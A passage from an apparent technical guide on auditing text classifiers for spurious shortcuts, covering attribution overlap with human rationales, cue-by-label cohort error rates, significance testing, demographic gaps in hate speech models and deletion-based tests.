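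Agreement with people is a poor basis for choosing an attribution method. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights scored 0.42 for agreement with the evidence people marked, while LIME scored 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for random scores. Yet deleting LIME's top words lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting the words with the most attention did, so LIME's highlights probably reflected the classifier better.

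### Eight patterns of agreement and error

Boggust and colleagues combine the measures with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns. The examples in the table come from a model that predicted reviewers' aroma scores from their beer reviews. The rationales were the sentences about aroma.

| Pattern | Prediction | Overlap | Example from the beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High intersection over union | Nearly every word about aroma |
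| Sufficient subset | Correct | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Only "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla" |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low intersection over union | "Zilch", from a remark about taste |
| Context dependent | Correct | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Aroma words plus "nutty", "cocoa" and "almond" |
| Confuser | Wrong | High intersection over union | Enthusiastic words about aroma, but a middling score from the reviewer |
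| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | "Vague" and "odor", but not the praise beside them |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low intersection over union | "Metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome", from elsewhere in the review |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Aroma words plus praise for other things |

"High" and "low" have no fixed thresholds, so the auditor sets them based on the distribution of scores. A highlight containing only one word of a ten-word rationale has perfect saliency coverage but an intersection over union of only 0.1. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore also require low saliency coverage, or "sufficient context" will include many harmless cases.

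Sufficient context is the main warning of a shortcut. The classifier got the answer right while apparently ignoring what people consider the evidence, so it must have relied on some other part of the text. These predictions also raise accuracy, and a review of errors alone will miss them. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist this category for a skin lesion classifier. It contained images that the classifier had correctly called benign because of artefacts that occurred only with benign lesions. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

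Distractors are worth reading alongside correct predictions with low overlap. If "spielberg" is repeatedly highlighted in those correct predictions and also in wrong ones, the auditor has found a possible spurious correlation and some counterexamples to it.

The other patterns can also contain shortcuts. When eight words are kept, the Spielberg review counts as context dependent because the highlight contains both the evidence and the cue. A researcher who used Shared Interest to study predictions of a beer's appearance found correct predictions based on the single word "beautiful". Saliency coverage was perfect because the word was inside the marked sentence, but the model had learned to detect general praise, not appearance. This is less likely when people mark single words instead of whole sentences.

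### What low overlap can mean besides a shortcut

A low score can have five innocent causes, in the sense that the classifier may be doing nothing wrong.

The rationale may be incomplete. Carton and colleagues give the example of a claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator marked evidence for the claim but left out the album's title, and the marked text doesn't settle the claim without it. The researcher who worked with the beer reviews also found missing and incorrect markings that he hadn't noticed when he studied the same data before.

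A text may contain redundant evidence. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. A classifier that relied on the other would have zero overlap with the annotation, even though that insult is valid evidence. If the annotator had marked both, the same highlight would have low ground truth coverage but full saliency coverage, which is another reason to ask people to mark all the evidence.

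A classifier that relies on features outside the marked evidence may be using legitimate context. A dermatologist was not worried when a skin classifier relied on the area slightly beyond the edge of a lesion, because cancerous cells can extend past the visible pigment. In text, "cocoa" and "almond" plausibly indicate a beer's aroma even when they appear outside the sentence on aroma.

The remaining causes are an unfaithful highlight and a poor threshold, which cuts off evidence that ranks just below it.

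Deletion tests help to separate these causes, but the size of a drop means little by itself. A classifier that predicts "no attack" even for an empty text will go on predicting it whatever the auditor deletes. Carton and colleagues therefore divide the drop by the largest one they would expect:

normalised drop = [p(full text) − p(text without the words)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

Here p is the probability the classifier assigns to the label it predicted for the full text. If p is 0.90 for the full text, 0.60 without the highlighted words and 0.50 for an empty text, the normalised drop is (0.90 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. If p is nearly the same for the full and empty texts, the test is uninformative for that text.

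An auditor can then work through the causes in this order:

1. Recalculate the overlap with several cuts. If the marked words rank just below the original cut and no unmarked words stand out above them, the threshold is to blame.
2. Delete the highlighted words and, separately, the same number of random words. If the normalised drops are similar, the highlight may be unfaithful, although a text with plenty of spare evidence can produce the same result. Repeat the test on many texts before blaming the method.
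3. Delete the marked words and show the rest to someone who has not seen the label. If they can still tell what it is, the text contains unmarked evidence, and the auditor should check whether the highlight falls on it. If the marked words alone would also have been enough, the evidence is redundant. Otherwise, the rationale is incomplete.
4. If people can no longer tell the label but the classifier still gets most such texts right, list the unmarked words that recur in its highlights. Those that should help to determine the label are legitimate context, and the others are suspected cues.

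Deleting the words people marked may have only a modest effect, even in a good classifier. Across six datasets, Carton and colleagues found that it lowered the probability RoBERTa assigned to its prediction by between 0.3 and 0.5 on average. A single text that keeps its predicted label after the deletion is therefore not a concern, but a word that recurs in fifty such texts is worth investigating.

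### When people mark different words

These comparisons assume that people agree on what the evidence is. In hate speech detection they often don't, and most research on the problem uses Mathew and colleagues' HateXplain dataset.

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, which the researchers found by searching for words on lists of abusive terms. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the researchers used the majority label. They excluded 919 posts from their analysis because all three workers chose different labels. For hateful and offensive posts, but not normal ones, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label. On average, they marked about 5.5 of a post's 23 words.

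Annotators' agreement on the labels was only 0.46 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rationales also concentrate on a few words. The three most common content words in the hate speech rationales, two slurs and a name for Muslims, appear in 30% of all hateful posts. A classifier that only spotted such words would overlap well with many rationales, so high overlap does not rule out this shortcut. Such a classifier would also flag members of a group who use a slur affectionately among themselves.

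*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested the effect of preserving annotators' disagreement instead of taking a majority vote. It used HateXplain and HateBRXplain. The latter contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled and marked with rationales. The BERT classifiers learned from the rationales as well as the labels, through one of two existing training methods. One method, from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), penalises a classifier when its attention departs from the words people marked.

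The researchers trained classifiers on hard, soft and intermediate rationales. A hard rationale contains the words that a majority marked. A soft rationale gives each word a weight, such as 0.67 if two of three people marked it. One intermediate version includes every word that anyone marked. The researchers took the classifier's attention as its highlight and scored it with hard measures, which need a cutoff, and with the area under the precision-recall curve, which they count as a soft measure. Token F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of saliency coverage and ground truth coverage. The results are for the attention-penalty method.

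| Training rationales | HateXplain: overlap F1 | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: area under curve | HateBRXplain: overlap F1 | HateBRXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (majority) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Soft, KL-divergence penalty | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Soft, soft cross-entropy penalty | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

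These figures only partly support Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds of measure generally favour softer rationales. On HateXplain, one soft version did better than the majority vote on two of three measures, but on the Brazilian comments the majority vote did best on all three. The researchers also used a single random seed.

Their comparison of the measures is more useful for an audit. Across the versions they trained on HateXplain, the correlation between overlap F1 (a score derived from intersection over union) and the area under the curve was 0.01. Knowing which classifier agreed best with people on one measure was almost no help in predicting which would agree best on the other.

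In their paper, a post abusing supporters of immigration shows that annotators who choose different labels can also mark different words as evidence. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked six and five words. A third labelled it only offensive and marked eight, including "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", which neither of the others had marked. A classifier trained on soft rationales highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked. Its saliency coverage is 6/9 = 0.67 against the majority's six words and 1 against the union. An auditor who kept only the majority's markings might have mistaken "idiot" for a shortcut.

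The union of the annotators' highlights, meaning every word that at least one of them marked, is the safer standard for finding shortcuts. A word that no annotator marked is more likely to be a shortcut than one that a minority marked, particularly since Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that rationales differ systematically between demographic groups. The auditor should also measure how much the annotators' highlights overlap. Muscato and colleagues report average intersections over union of 0.35 and 0.67. The lower figure is apparently for HateXplain, but their sentence names the Brazilian dataset twice. If two people reach only 0.35, a classifier that scores 0.35 against one of them matches that person's highlights as well as the other person does.

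Labels can also be wrong, which would put predictions in the wrong half of the eight patterns. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, the classifier's predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test labels. Two researchers reviewed those cases and considered 335 problematic, including posts labelled normal that used derogatory language about a group. They didn't review the remaining labels, so the error rate among those is unknown. It seems wise to check a distractor's label before attributing the error to the classifier.

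### When nobody has marked the evidence

Most real datasets have labels but no rationales. The easiest substitute is to judge individual words instead of texts, as Wang and Culotta did with strong predictors such as "spielberg". They suggest labelling a small set of words as genuine or spurious, training a second classifier on those judgements and applying it to the remaining words. Judging words individually fails when a word's role depends on its neighbours, as with "3" in "3 out of 10".

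Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, remove the human judge altogether. Their method, TOKI, checks whether the words behind a correct prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class:

1. Run an attribution method on correct predictions in the training data and pool the top words for each class.
2. Group the pooled words by the similarity of their embeddings.
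3. Keep the groups whose average embedding is close enough to the name of the class. The words in these groups are its keywords.
4. For a new prediction, treat each highlighted word as related if the most similar word in the pool is a keyword.
5. Add up the scores of the related words and those of the unrelated words. Call the prediction trustworthy if the related total is at least as large.

The grouping matters because evidence may be only indirectly related to a class name. For example, "extension" is close to "file", which is close to "computer", even though "extension" and "computer" are not obviously close. When Tung and colleagues compared words directly with class names instead, the method rejected almost every prediction on HateXplain.

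The evaluation of TOKI covered about 8,000 correct predictions. For HateXplain, a prediction counted as trustworthy if people had marked at least half of the highlighted words (a saliency coverage of 0.5 or more). With LIME, TOKI agreed with this standard in 93% of cases, but approving every prediction would have scored 91%, because 91% were trustworthy. On a set of software bug reports, approving everything would have scored 98%, compared with TOKI's 96%. TOKI's success at finding untrustworthy predictions is more useful to know than its overall agreement. On HateXplain, it caught about 200 of the 304 untrustworthy predictions (66%) and wrongly flagged about 117 trustworthy ones. This makes TOKI a reasonable way to choose which predictions a person reads first, but it doesn't replace that person's review.

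TOKI's errors are also systematic. It should tend to accept a shortcut that is related in meaning to the class, such as the name of a frequently attacked group in a hate speech classifier, or "beautiful" in a model of a beer's appearance. It may reject legitimate evidence that has little meaning by itself, such as "not". If the highlights are unfaithful to the model, TOKI's results will be too, since it checks only whether the highlights are plausible.

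A large language model could instead mark the rationales in each text. It handles context better than a list of keywords, but it may have learned the same association as the classifier. It would then mark "spielberg" as evidence, and the classifier's reliance on that word would look like agreement with the rationale. If the prompt includes the label, the language model may also mark something even when the text contains no evidence. Asking one model several times is a poor substitute for asking several people, because its answers may share the same mistakes.

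The auditor can check a language model's marks by having people mark a random sample of the same texts, plus extra texts that contain the words most common in the classifier's highlights. The auditor should compare the marks separately for each word, because the language model could match people on 95% of words and still be wrong every time about a name that is common in the highlights.

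## Comparing cohorts to see where the cue misleads

Highlights and human rationales give the auditor a list of suspicious words. For each word, the auditor then finds texts where it points to the wrong label and measures the classifier's error rate on them. Computing error rates requires only labels and predictions, so this works even when no attribution method has passed the planting test.

### The cue-by-label grid

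The auditor sorts the test texts by whether they contain the cue and by their correct label. With two labels, this gives four cohorts. In an invented example, a classifier labels 2,000 film reviews, and the suspected cue is "spielberg":

| Cohort | Reviews | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spielberg", favourable | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| "spielberg", unfavourable | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| No "spielberg", favourable | 920 | 74 | 8.0% |
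| No "spielberg", unfavourable | 980 | 78 | 8.0% |

Overall accuracy is 92%. The error rate is 9% for all reviews with the cue and 8% for all reviews without it, so splitting by the cue alone would reveal almost nothing. The name makes the classifier more accurate on favourable reviews and less accurate on unfavourable ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The 20 unfavourable reviews that mention Spielberg are the counterexample cohort. In the favourable reviews that mention him, the name and the evidence support the same label, so a classifier that weighs the evidence and one that looks only for the name give the same answers. Their answers differ only in the counterexample cohort.

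This cohort should be compared with the 980 unfavourable reviews without the name, because they have the same correct label. If the labels differ, their effect can be mistaken for the cue's. In *meval*, a toolbox for comparing groups of patients, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found that a skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some of them. A measure unaffected by how common each label is showed no significant difference. Their toolbox compares each group with one that differs in every attribute, which here would mean favourable reviews without the name, but an auditor testing a cue should change only the cue.

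With more than two labels, only the counterexample cohort's errors towards the suggested label count as signs of the shortcut.

### What to measure in each cohort

Let D_cy be the test texts with cue status c (1 if present, 0 if absent) and correct label y, and let n_cy be their number. The error rate is the share of these texts for which the prediction ŷ is wrong:

e_cy = (1/n_cy) Σ_{i ∈ D_cy} 1[ŷ_i ≠ y_i]

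Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cohort where the classifier does worst:

WGA = min_{c,y} (1 − e_cy)

In the example, worst-group accuracy is 65%. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines groups in the same way and treats this number as the one to maximise in training. It is less suited to an audit because a cohort can have the lowest accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue. The difference e_1y − e_0y, here 27 points for unfavourable reviews, is more specific to the cue. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, reports worst-group accuracy together with accuracy on examples where the cue agrees with the label. Reporting both would reveal a repair that corrects predictions on the counterexamples but makes previously correct predictions wrong.

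The mean attribution to the cue is the average share of a text's total attribution score that falls on it:

a_y = (1/n_1y) Σ_{i ∈ D_1y} |s_i(cue)| / Σ_j |s_ij|

Here s_ij is the score of word j in text i. Dividing by the total corrects for raw scores whose scale can differ between texts. The share shrinks as texts get longer, so the auditor should compare it with the share for a similar word, such as another director's name, in reviews of similar length. The auditor can also compare the seven misclassified counterexamples with the 13 correct ones. If the name caused the errors, it should usually receive a larger share in the misclassified reviews, and a method that keeps the sign of the scores should show it pushing towards "favourable".

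To measure overlap with human rationales, the auditor averages saliency coverage over each cohort. Saliency coverage is the share of the highlighted text that people also marked. This takes little annotation, since people need to mark only the counterexamples and a sample of the comparison cohort.

### Reading the measurements together

In the table, "more errors" and "lower overlap" describe the counterexample cohort relative to texts with the same label and no cue.

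| More errors? | Attribution to the cue | Lower overlap? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Yes | The classifier uses the cue as a shortcut |
| Yes | High | No | The classifier uses the cue alongside real evidence, or people marked the cue as evidence |
| Yes | Low | Yes | The classifier uses something that accompanies the cue, or the highlights miss the cue |
| Yes | Low | No | The texts are harder, or some labels are wrong |
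| No | High | Yes | The cue moves the probability but seldom the label, or the method flags the word in any classifier |
| No | High | No | The classifier responds to the cue, but the evidence outweighs it |
| No | Low | Yes | The classifier relies on some other unmarked word |
| No | Low | No | There is no sign of a shortcut |

When attribution is high but the error rate is not, the auditor should compare average probabilities as well as error rates. A name that raises the probability of "favourable" from 0.05 to 0.30 causes no errors in clearly unfavourable reviews, but it could change the prediction for a lukewarm one.

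Even the first combination is only strong circumstantial evidence, because the cohorts contain different reviews, so the auditor still has to edit the texts.

### Finding cohorts when no cue is suspected

An auditor without a suspect can average each word's attribution scores over many texts. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, did this for a BERT classifier that guesses whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from the Social Democrats or the Moderates, the two main parties. They ran LIME on 2,000 held-out speeches and kept the ten most important words from each correct prediction. For each party, they scored word j as

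h_j = (1/m_j) Σ_i W_ij

where W_ij is the word's LIME score in speech i and m_j is the number of times the word occurs. They dropped words that appeared in only one or two speeches.

The top words for the Moderates included the Swedish for "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency". Those for the Social Democrats included "moderate-led" and an abbreviation for the Christian Democrats. The researchers had tried to delete party names beforehand, because naming an opponent reveals the speaker's own side, but the averages showed that some of these clues had survived.

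Dividing by m_j pushes common words to the bottom of the list, as the researchers intended, but it could make an auditor miss a shortcut based on style. When the researchers instead sorted the explanations by type of word, general words outweighed political ones in 1,789 of the 2,000 speeches. The classifier classified 79% of those speeches correctly, compared with 88% of the others. An auditor should also include wrong predictions, because shortcuts do harm by causing errors.

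Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, averaged over all texts with a given label instead, which favours frequent words. For a BERT classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, the ten highest-ranked words were swear words and insults. Inserting one of them at a random place in a non-toxic comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. The words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the data raised it by 31 points, and identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim" raised it by 6. Both averages are worth calculating, because one brings out rare cues and the other common ones.

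**Clustering salience maps.** Averages treat words separately, but Ebert and colleagues also looked for groups of texts in which the same combination of words matters. They represented each text as a list with one entry for every item in the model's vocabulary, kept the five highest gradient-norm scores, and set the other entries to zero. They then rescaled the lists to the same vector length and used the k-means algorithm to group similar ones.

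As a check, they planted a two-token shortcut in short film reviews. One of three clusters contained all 227 reviews with the shortcut and no others. They then clustered 2,500 full-length reviews that another BERT classifier had labeled negative. The most important terms in one of the five clusters were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and 98% of its reviews contained a numerical rating such as "3 out of 10".

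With five clusters, no method that ignored attribution scores produced a cluster in which more than 16% of the reviews had ratings. Word counts help little because "3" appears in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. With 20 clusters, grouping the texts by BERT's internal summary of each did produce a cluster in which 94% of the reviews had ratings, but it held only about a fifth of all the reviews with ratings. Five clusters based on integrated gradients did no better than those that ignored attribution scores, so the result depends on an attribution method that suits the model. Even the gradient-norm cluster held only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. In most of the other half, at most one digit was among the five top-scoring terms.

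In the Wikipedia data, a plot of the same lists showed a dense group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". Software had generated these comments, which made up more than 1% of the test set and contained nothing the classifier could use to learn about toxicity. The method ignores word order, so it cannot find a shortcut that depends on order, text length or a word's position.

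**Grouping by sparse-autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a classifier's internal representation of each token using only a few of its thousands of units. Because so few units are active at once, each one, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that groups texts into a cohort for each feature. The example classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The classifier represents each token with 768 numbers, which the autoencoder reconstructs from eight of 6,144 features. A feature's cohort contains every article with at least one token that activates the feature. For each cohort, SAEfarer shows how often the classifier confused each pair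 of topics, and the user can rank features by overall error rate or by a particular mistake.

Some of the features they found responded to sports statistics, Nintendo consoles, hostages and emotions about the economy. One was linked to science and technology articles that the classifier mistook for business news. In a pilot study, five PhD students explored the classifier for 30 minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some features made no sense to them. When a feature had a high error rate, the students sometimes couldn't tell from the short snippets on screen whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

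Kerrigan and colleagues do not report a confirmed shortcut, and they note that their rankings show correlation rather than causation. Their cohorts can also be impure. For example, one feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Space Shuttle and more weakly to a person being "shuttled" somewhere. Requiring a minimum activation would give cleaner cohorts.

Features have an advantage over word lists because they can capture a topic or style. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted correlations in a text collection, such as one between Croatian text and heavy emoji use. It recovered them using sparse-autoencoder features, while a large language model that read the texts in batches found them inconsistently.

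Automatic grouping can reveal accuracy gaps that obvious categories miss. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) clustered chest X-rays into 15 groups and found accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for groups based on recorded attributes such as age and sex. But the clustering used the classifier's predictions as well as image features. The group with the lowest accuracy was almost all positive predictions, so it was bound to contain many false alarms. An auditor should define cohorts by the text and the correct label, not the prediction.

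### Telling a real gap from chance

Seven errors in 20 reviews could be bad luck. To see how precise the figure is, the auditor can calculate a Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for error rates. If p is the observed rate in n texts and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 18% to 57% for the 20 counterexamples and from 6% to 10% for the 980 comparison reviews. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), fails in small cohorts. If the classifier made no errors in 20 reviews, the textbook interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that the true error rate is certainly 0%. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%.

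A two-proportion test asks how surprising the difference would be if both cohorts had the same true error rate:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p̄(1−p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here p̄ is the combined error rate of the two cohorts, 85/1,000. The result is z = 4.3. If the cohorts had the same underlying error rate, the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would be about 0.00001. Ravuru and Srivastava use a one-sided test of this kind to screen cues before editing texts.

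The formula is unreliable when the expected number of errors in a cohort is small, and here it is only 1.7. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the ways 85 errors could fall among 1,000 reviews. It gives a probability of about 0.0008, which is still small but far larger than 0.00001.

That difference matters when the auditor tests many cues. With 100 harmless words and a threshold of 0.05, about five would look like shortcuts by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005. "Spielberg" meets this threshold under the approximate test but not under the exact one.

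Holm's version of the correction is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest probability with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first probability that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest probability is at most 0.05 × k/100, and flags the k cues with the smallest probabilities. It would flag "Spielberg" if at least one other word had a smaller probability. This method seems the better choice for a first screen, because the later editing test can remove some false alarms.

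No correction helps if the auditor chose the cue by looking at the same errors. If they noticed a word in the highlights of wrong predictions, the texts in that sample that contain it will naturally have a high error rate. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. The remedy is to divide the test set before looking at it, search for cues in one half and compare cohorts in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava do this when testing whether a pattern is associated with a label, and they keep only the associations that hold in both parts.

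The auditor should also work out how large a gap the data could reveal. Suppose the error rate in a very large comparison cohort is 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 18% with a single one-sided test, the auditor needs roughly 60 counterexamples. Detecting a rise to 13% takes about 210, and correcting for testing many cues requires more.

Real cohorts are often too small to detect gaps reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, calculated that even 8,000 patients per group would give a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap on its measure, which depends on the patients who had the outcome. The median group had 308 patients. Counterexamples are scarcer still when one label is rare. If there are too few counterexamples, the auditor can search unlabelled texts for the cue and have people label the texts found.

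### Agreement with rationales across demographic groups

The same comparison works when the cohorts are posts about different groups of people. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) asked whether a hate speech classifier's highlights match human rationales equally well across the groups that posts target. They used HateXplain and eight target groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people. They measured agreement for each post as the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged these scores within each group, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest.

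With integrated gradients, they report a gap of 0.08 for BERT and 0.06 for RoBERTa. To reduce it, they trained a RoBERTa classifier with two extra outputs. One predicts which words people marked. The other, called the adversary, tries to guess the target group from the classifier's internal representation. The shared part of the network learns to minimise

L_label + 0.2 · L_rationale − 0.5 · L_group

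where each L is the error of one output. The minus sign rewards the network for making the adversary's guesses worse, so that the representation reveals less about the group.

The researchers also trained versions with only one of the additions:

| Training | Accuracy | Agreement with rationales | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
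| Labels and adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on rationales improved agreement overall but barely narrowed the gap. Most of the narrowing came from adding the adversary. Gaps measured with SHAP followed the same pattern, falling from 0.049 to 0.043 with rationales alone and to 0.020 with rationales and the adversary. Raising the adversary's weight from 0.5 to 1.0 narrowed the integrated-gradients gap further, to 0.024, but lowered the F1 score by about half a point.

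The exact figures deserve some caution. BERT's scores for individual groups range from 0.47 for refugees to 0.58 for women, a gap of 0.11, not 0.08. Plain RoBERTa's accuracy is 69.2% in the main comparison and 74.8% in the table above, so the full method improves accuracy by either 7 points or 1.5. Talukdar and colleagues used one random seed. Their data contain a separate row for each annotator and target group, so the same post can appear several times, and the reported significance is probably too strong as a result. They acknowledge that the estimates for refugees and white people, the two smallest groups, are less certain.

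A classifier can also have a small gap while relying on poor evidence. If it relied on the name of the targeted group in every post, its agreement could be equally poor for all eight groups, and the gap would be zero. The group averages are more useful for an audit than the gap, because a low average shows where to start reading highlights.

### Swapping identities in the same sentence

Talukdar and colleagues compared different posts for each group, and the mix of hateful, offensive and normal posts varied between groups, so some of the gap could come from the posts themselves. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this by keeping the sentence fixed and changing only the group it mentions.

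Wang and Song used HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detection. It includes 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They tested four large language models that classified the sentences from instructions, without further training. All four scored at least 95% when their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful sentences were averaged.

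For each group g, they calculated the excess error, the difference between its error rate and the average for the other six groups on the same set of templates T:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_{t ∈ T} [ e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th ]

Here e_tg is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it mentions group g, and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculated this separately for hateful and non-hateful templates.

One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, looked biased against posts about Black people, but the gap was smaller when all groups were compared on the same templates. In the full collection, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Of the 13 false positives, 8 contained slurs reclaimed by the group they target, and HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess was 3.6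 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

Wang and Song conclude that false-positive gaps largely reflect which sentences the benchmark contains for each group. That seems right for most of the gap. The interval leaves room for a real difference, but it is weak evidence for one because it barely excludes zero and comes from one of 28 combinations of model and group. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still an error and could silence people, but it does not show that the model treats the same sentence differently when it mentions Black people.

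The gap in missed hate speech remained under the control. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups (interval 5.4 to 11.2), and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often (2.3 to 6.6). Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its stated reasons showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates it missed for women, though they may not reflect how it reached its labels.

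HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigration status. When the models were given this definition, Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Ordinary test sets rarely contain the same sentence for every group. An auditor can still sort each cohort by kind of text, such as insults, quotations and reclaimed slurs, and compare error rates within each kind. If a kind of text appears in only one cohort, the auditor should count its errors separately.

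## Testing whether the classifier uses a suspected cue

Highlights can be unfaithful, and texts that contain a cue can differ from other texts in other ways too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative texts that also contain more typos. A model that reacts only to typos would then appear to react to sentiment.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared cohorts for ten suspected cues in two classifiers, and all 20 comparisons pointed to a shortcut. When they edited the cues out of texts, they could confirm only 15 of the 20. An auditor therefore has to change the cue, keep the rest of the text the same, and check whether the prediction changes. In order of increasing effort, the auditor can delete the cue, replace it, insert it into texts that lack it, or retrain the classifier without it.

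### Deleting the cue

DeYoung and colleagues define two deletion scores for a single text. Let j be the label that the classifier predicts for the full text x, let m(x)_j be the probability it gives that label, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r alone)_j

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is confusingly named, because its score is low when those words are enough by themselves to support the prediction.

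The logistic regression with invented coefficients of −1.5 for "boring" and +2 for "spielberg" gives "a boring film by spielberg" a 0.62 probability of being favourable. Without "spielberg" the probability is 0.18, and with "spielberg" alone it is 0.88. The comprehensiveness of the name is therefore 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44, and its sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.88 = −0.26. The sufficiency is negative because the predicted probability is higher for the name alone than for the full text.

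Both scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores on film reviews over highlights of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. LIME's highlights scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, while random words scored 0.06 and 0.33. To test one cue instead of a whole highlight, the auditor deletes only the cue from every text that contains it. As a control, the auditor deletes a similar word from the same texts, such as another person's name.

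Deletion is unreliable when it produces text unlike anything in the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words. If the auditor replaces the word with BERT's mask token, the classifier's output depends largely on its random starting values and other settings, because it was not trained on that input. A deletion score based on that output would partly measure the effect of those values and settings.

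The method of removing words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same words in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. For BERT on short film reviews, setting the words' embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the words with the mask token. Using the mask token and blocking attention to the removed words were the two methods that lowered accuracy least. They also trained classifiers on extra copies of the texts with most words missing, so that such inputs resembled the training data. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. It helps someone who is about to train a classifier, but an auditor who already has one would be testing a different model.

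*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily comprehensiveness can be gamed. The paper added a component that recognises texts with missing words and adjusts the classifier's output for them. On reports of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency may also disagree with other deletion tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the explanations needing the fewest deletions to change a prediction may have the worst sufficiency. For an audit, I would trust the difference between deleting the cue and deleting its control far more than either score alone.

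### Replacing it with a neutral equivalent

Replacing a suspected cue with a similar word keeps the text grammatical. For example, the auditor can replace "spielberg" with the name of a director that appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews. As a control, the auditor can swap one such neutral name for another to measure how much the classifier reacts to any change of name.

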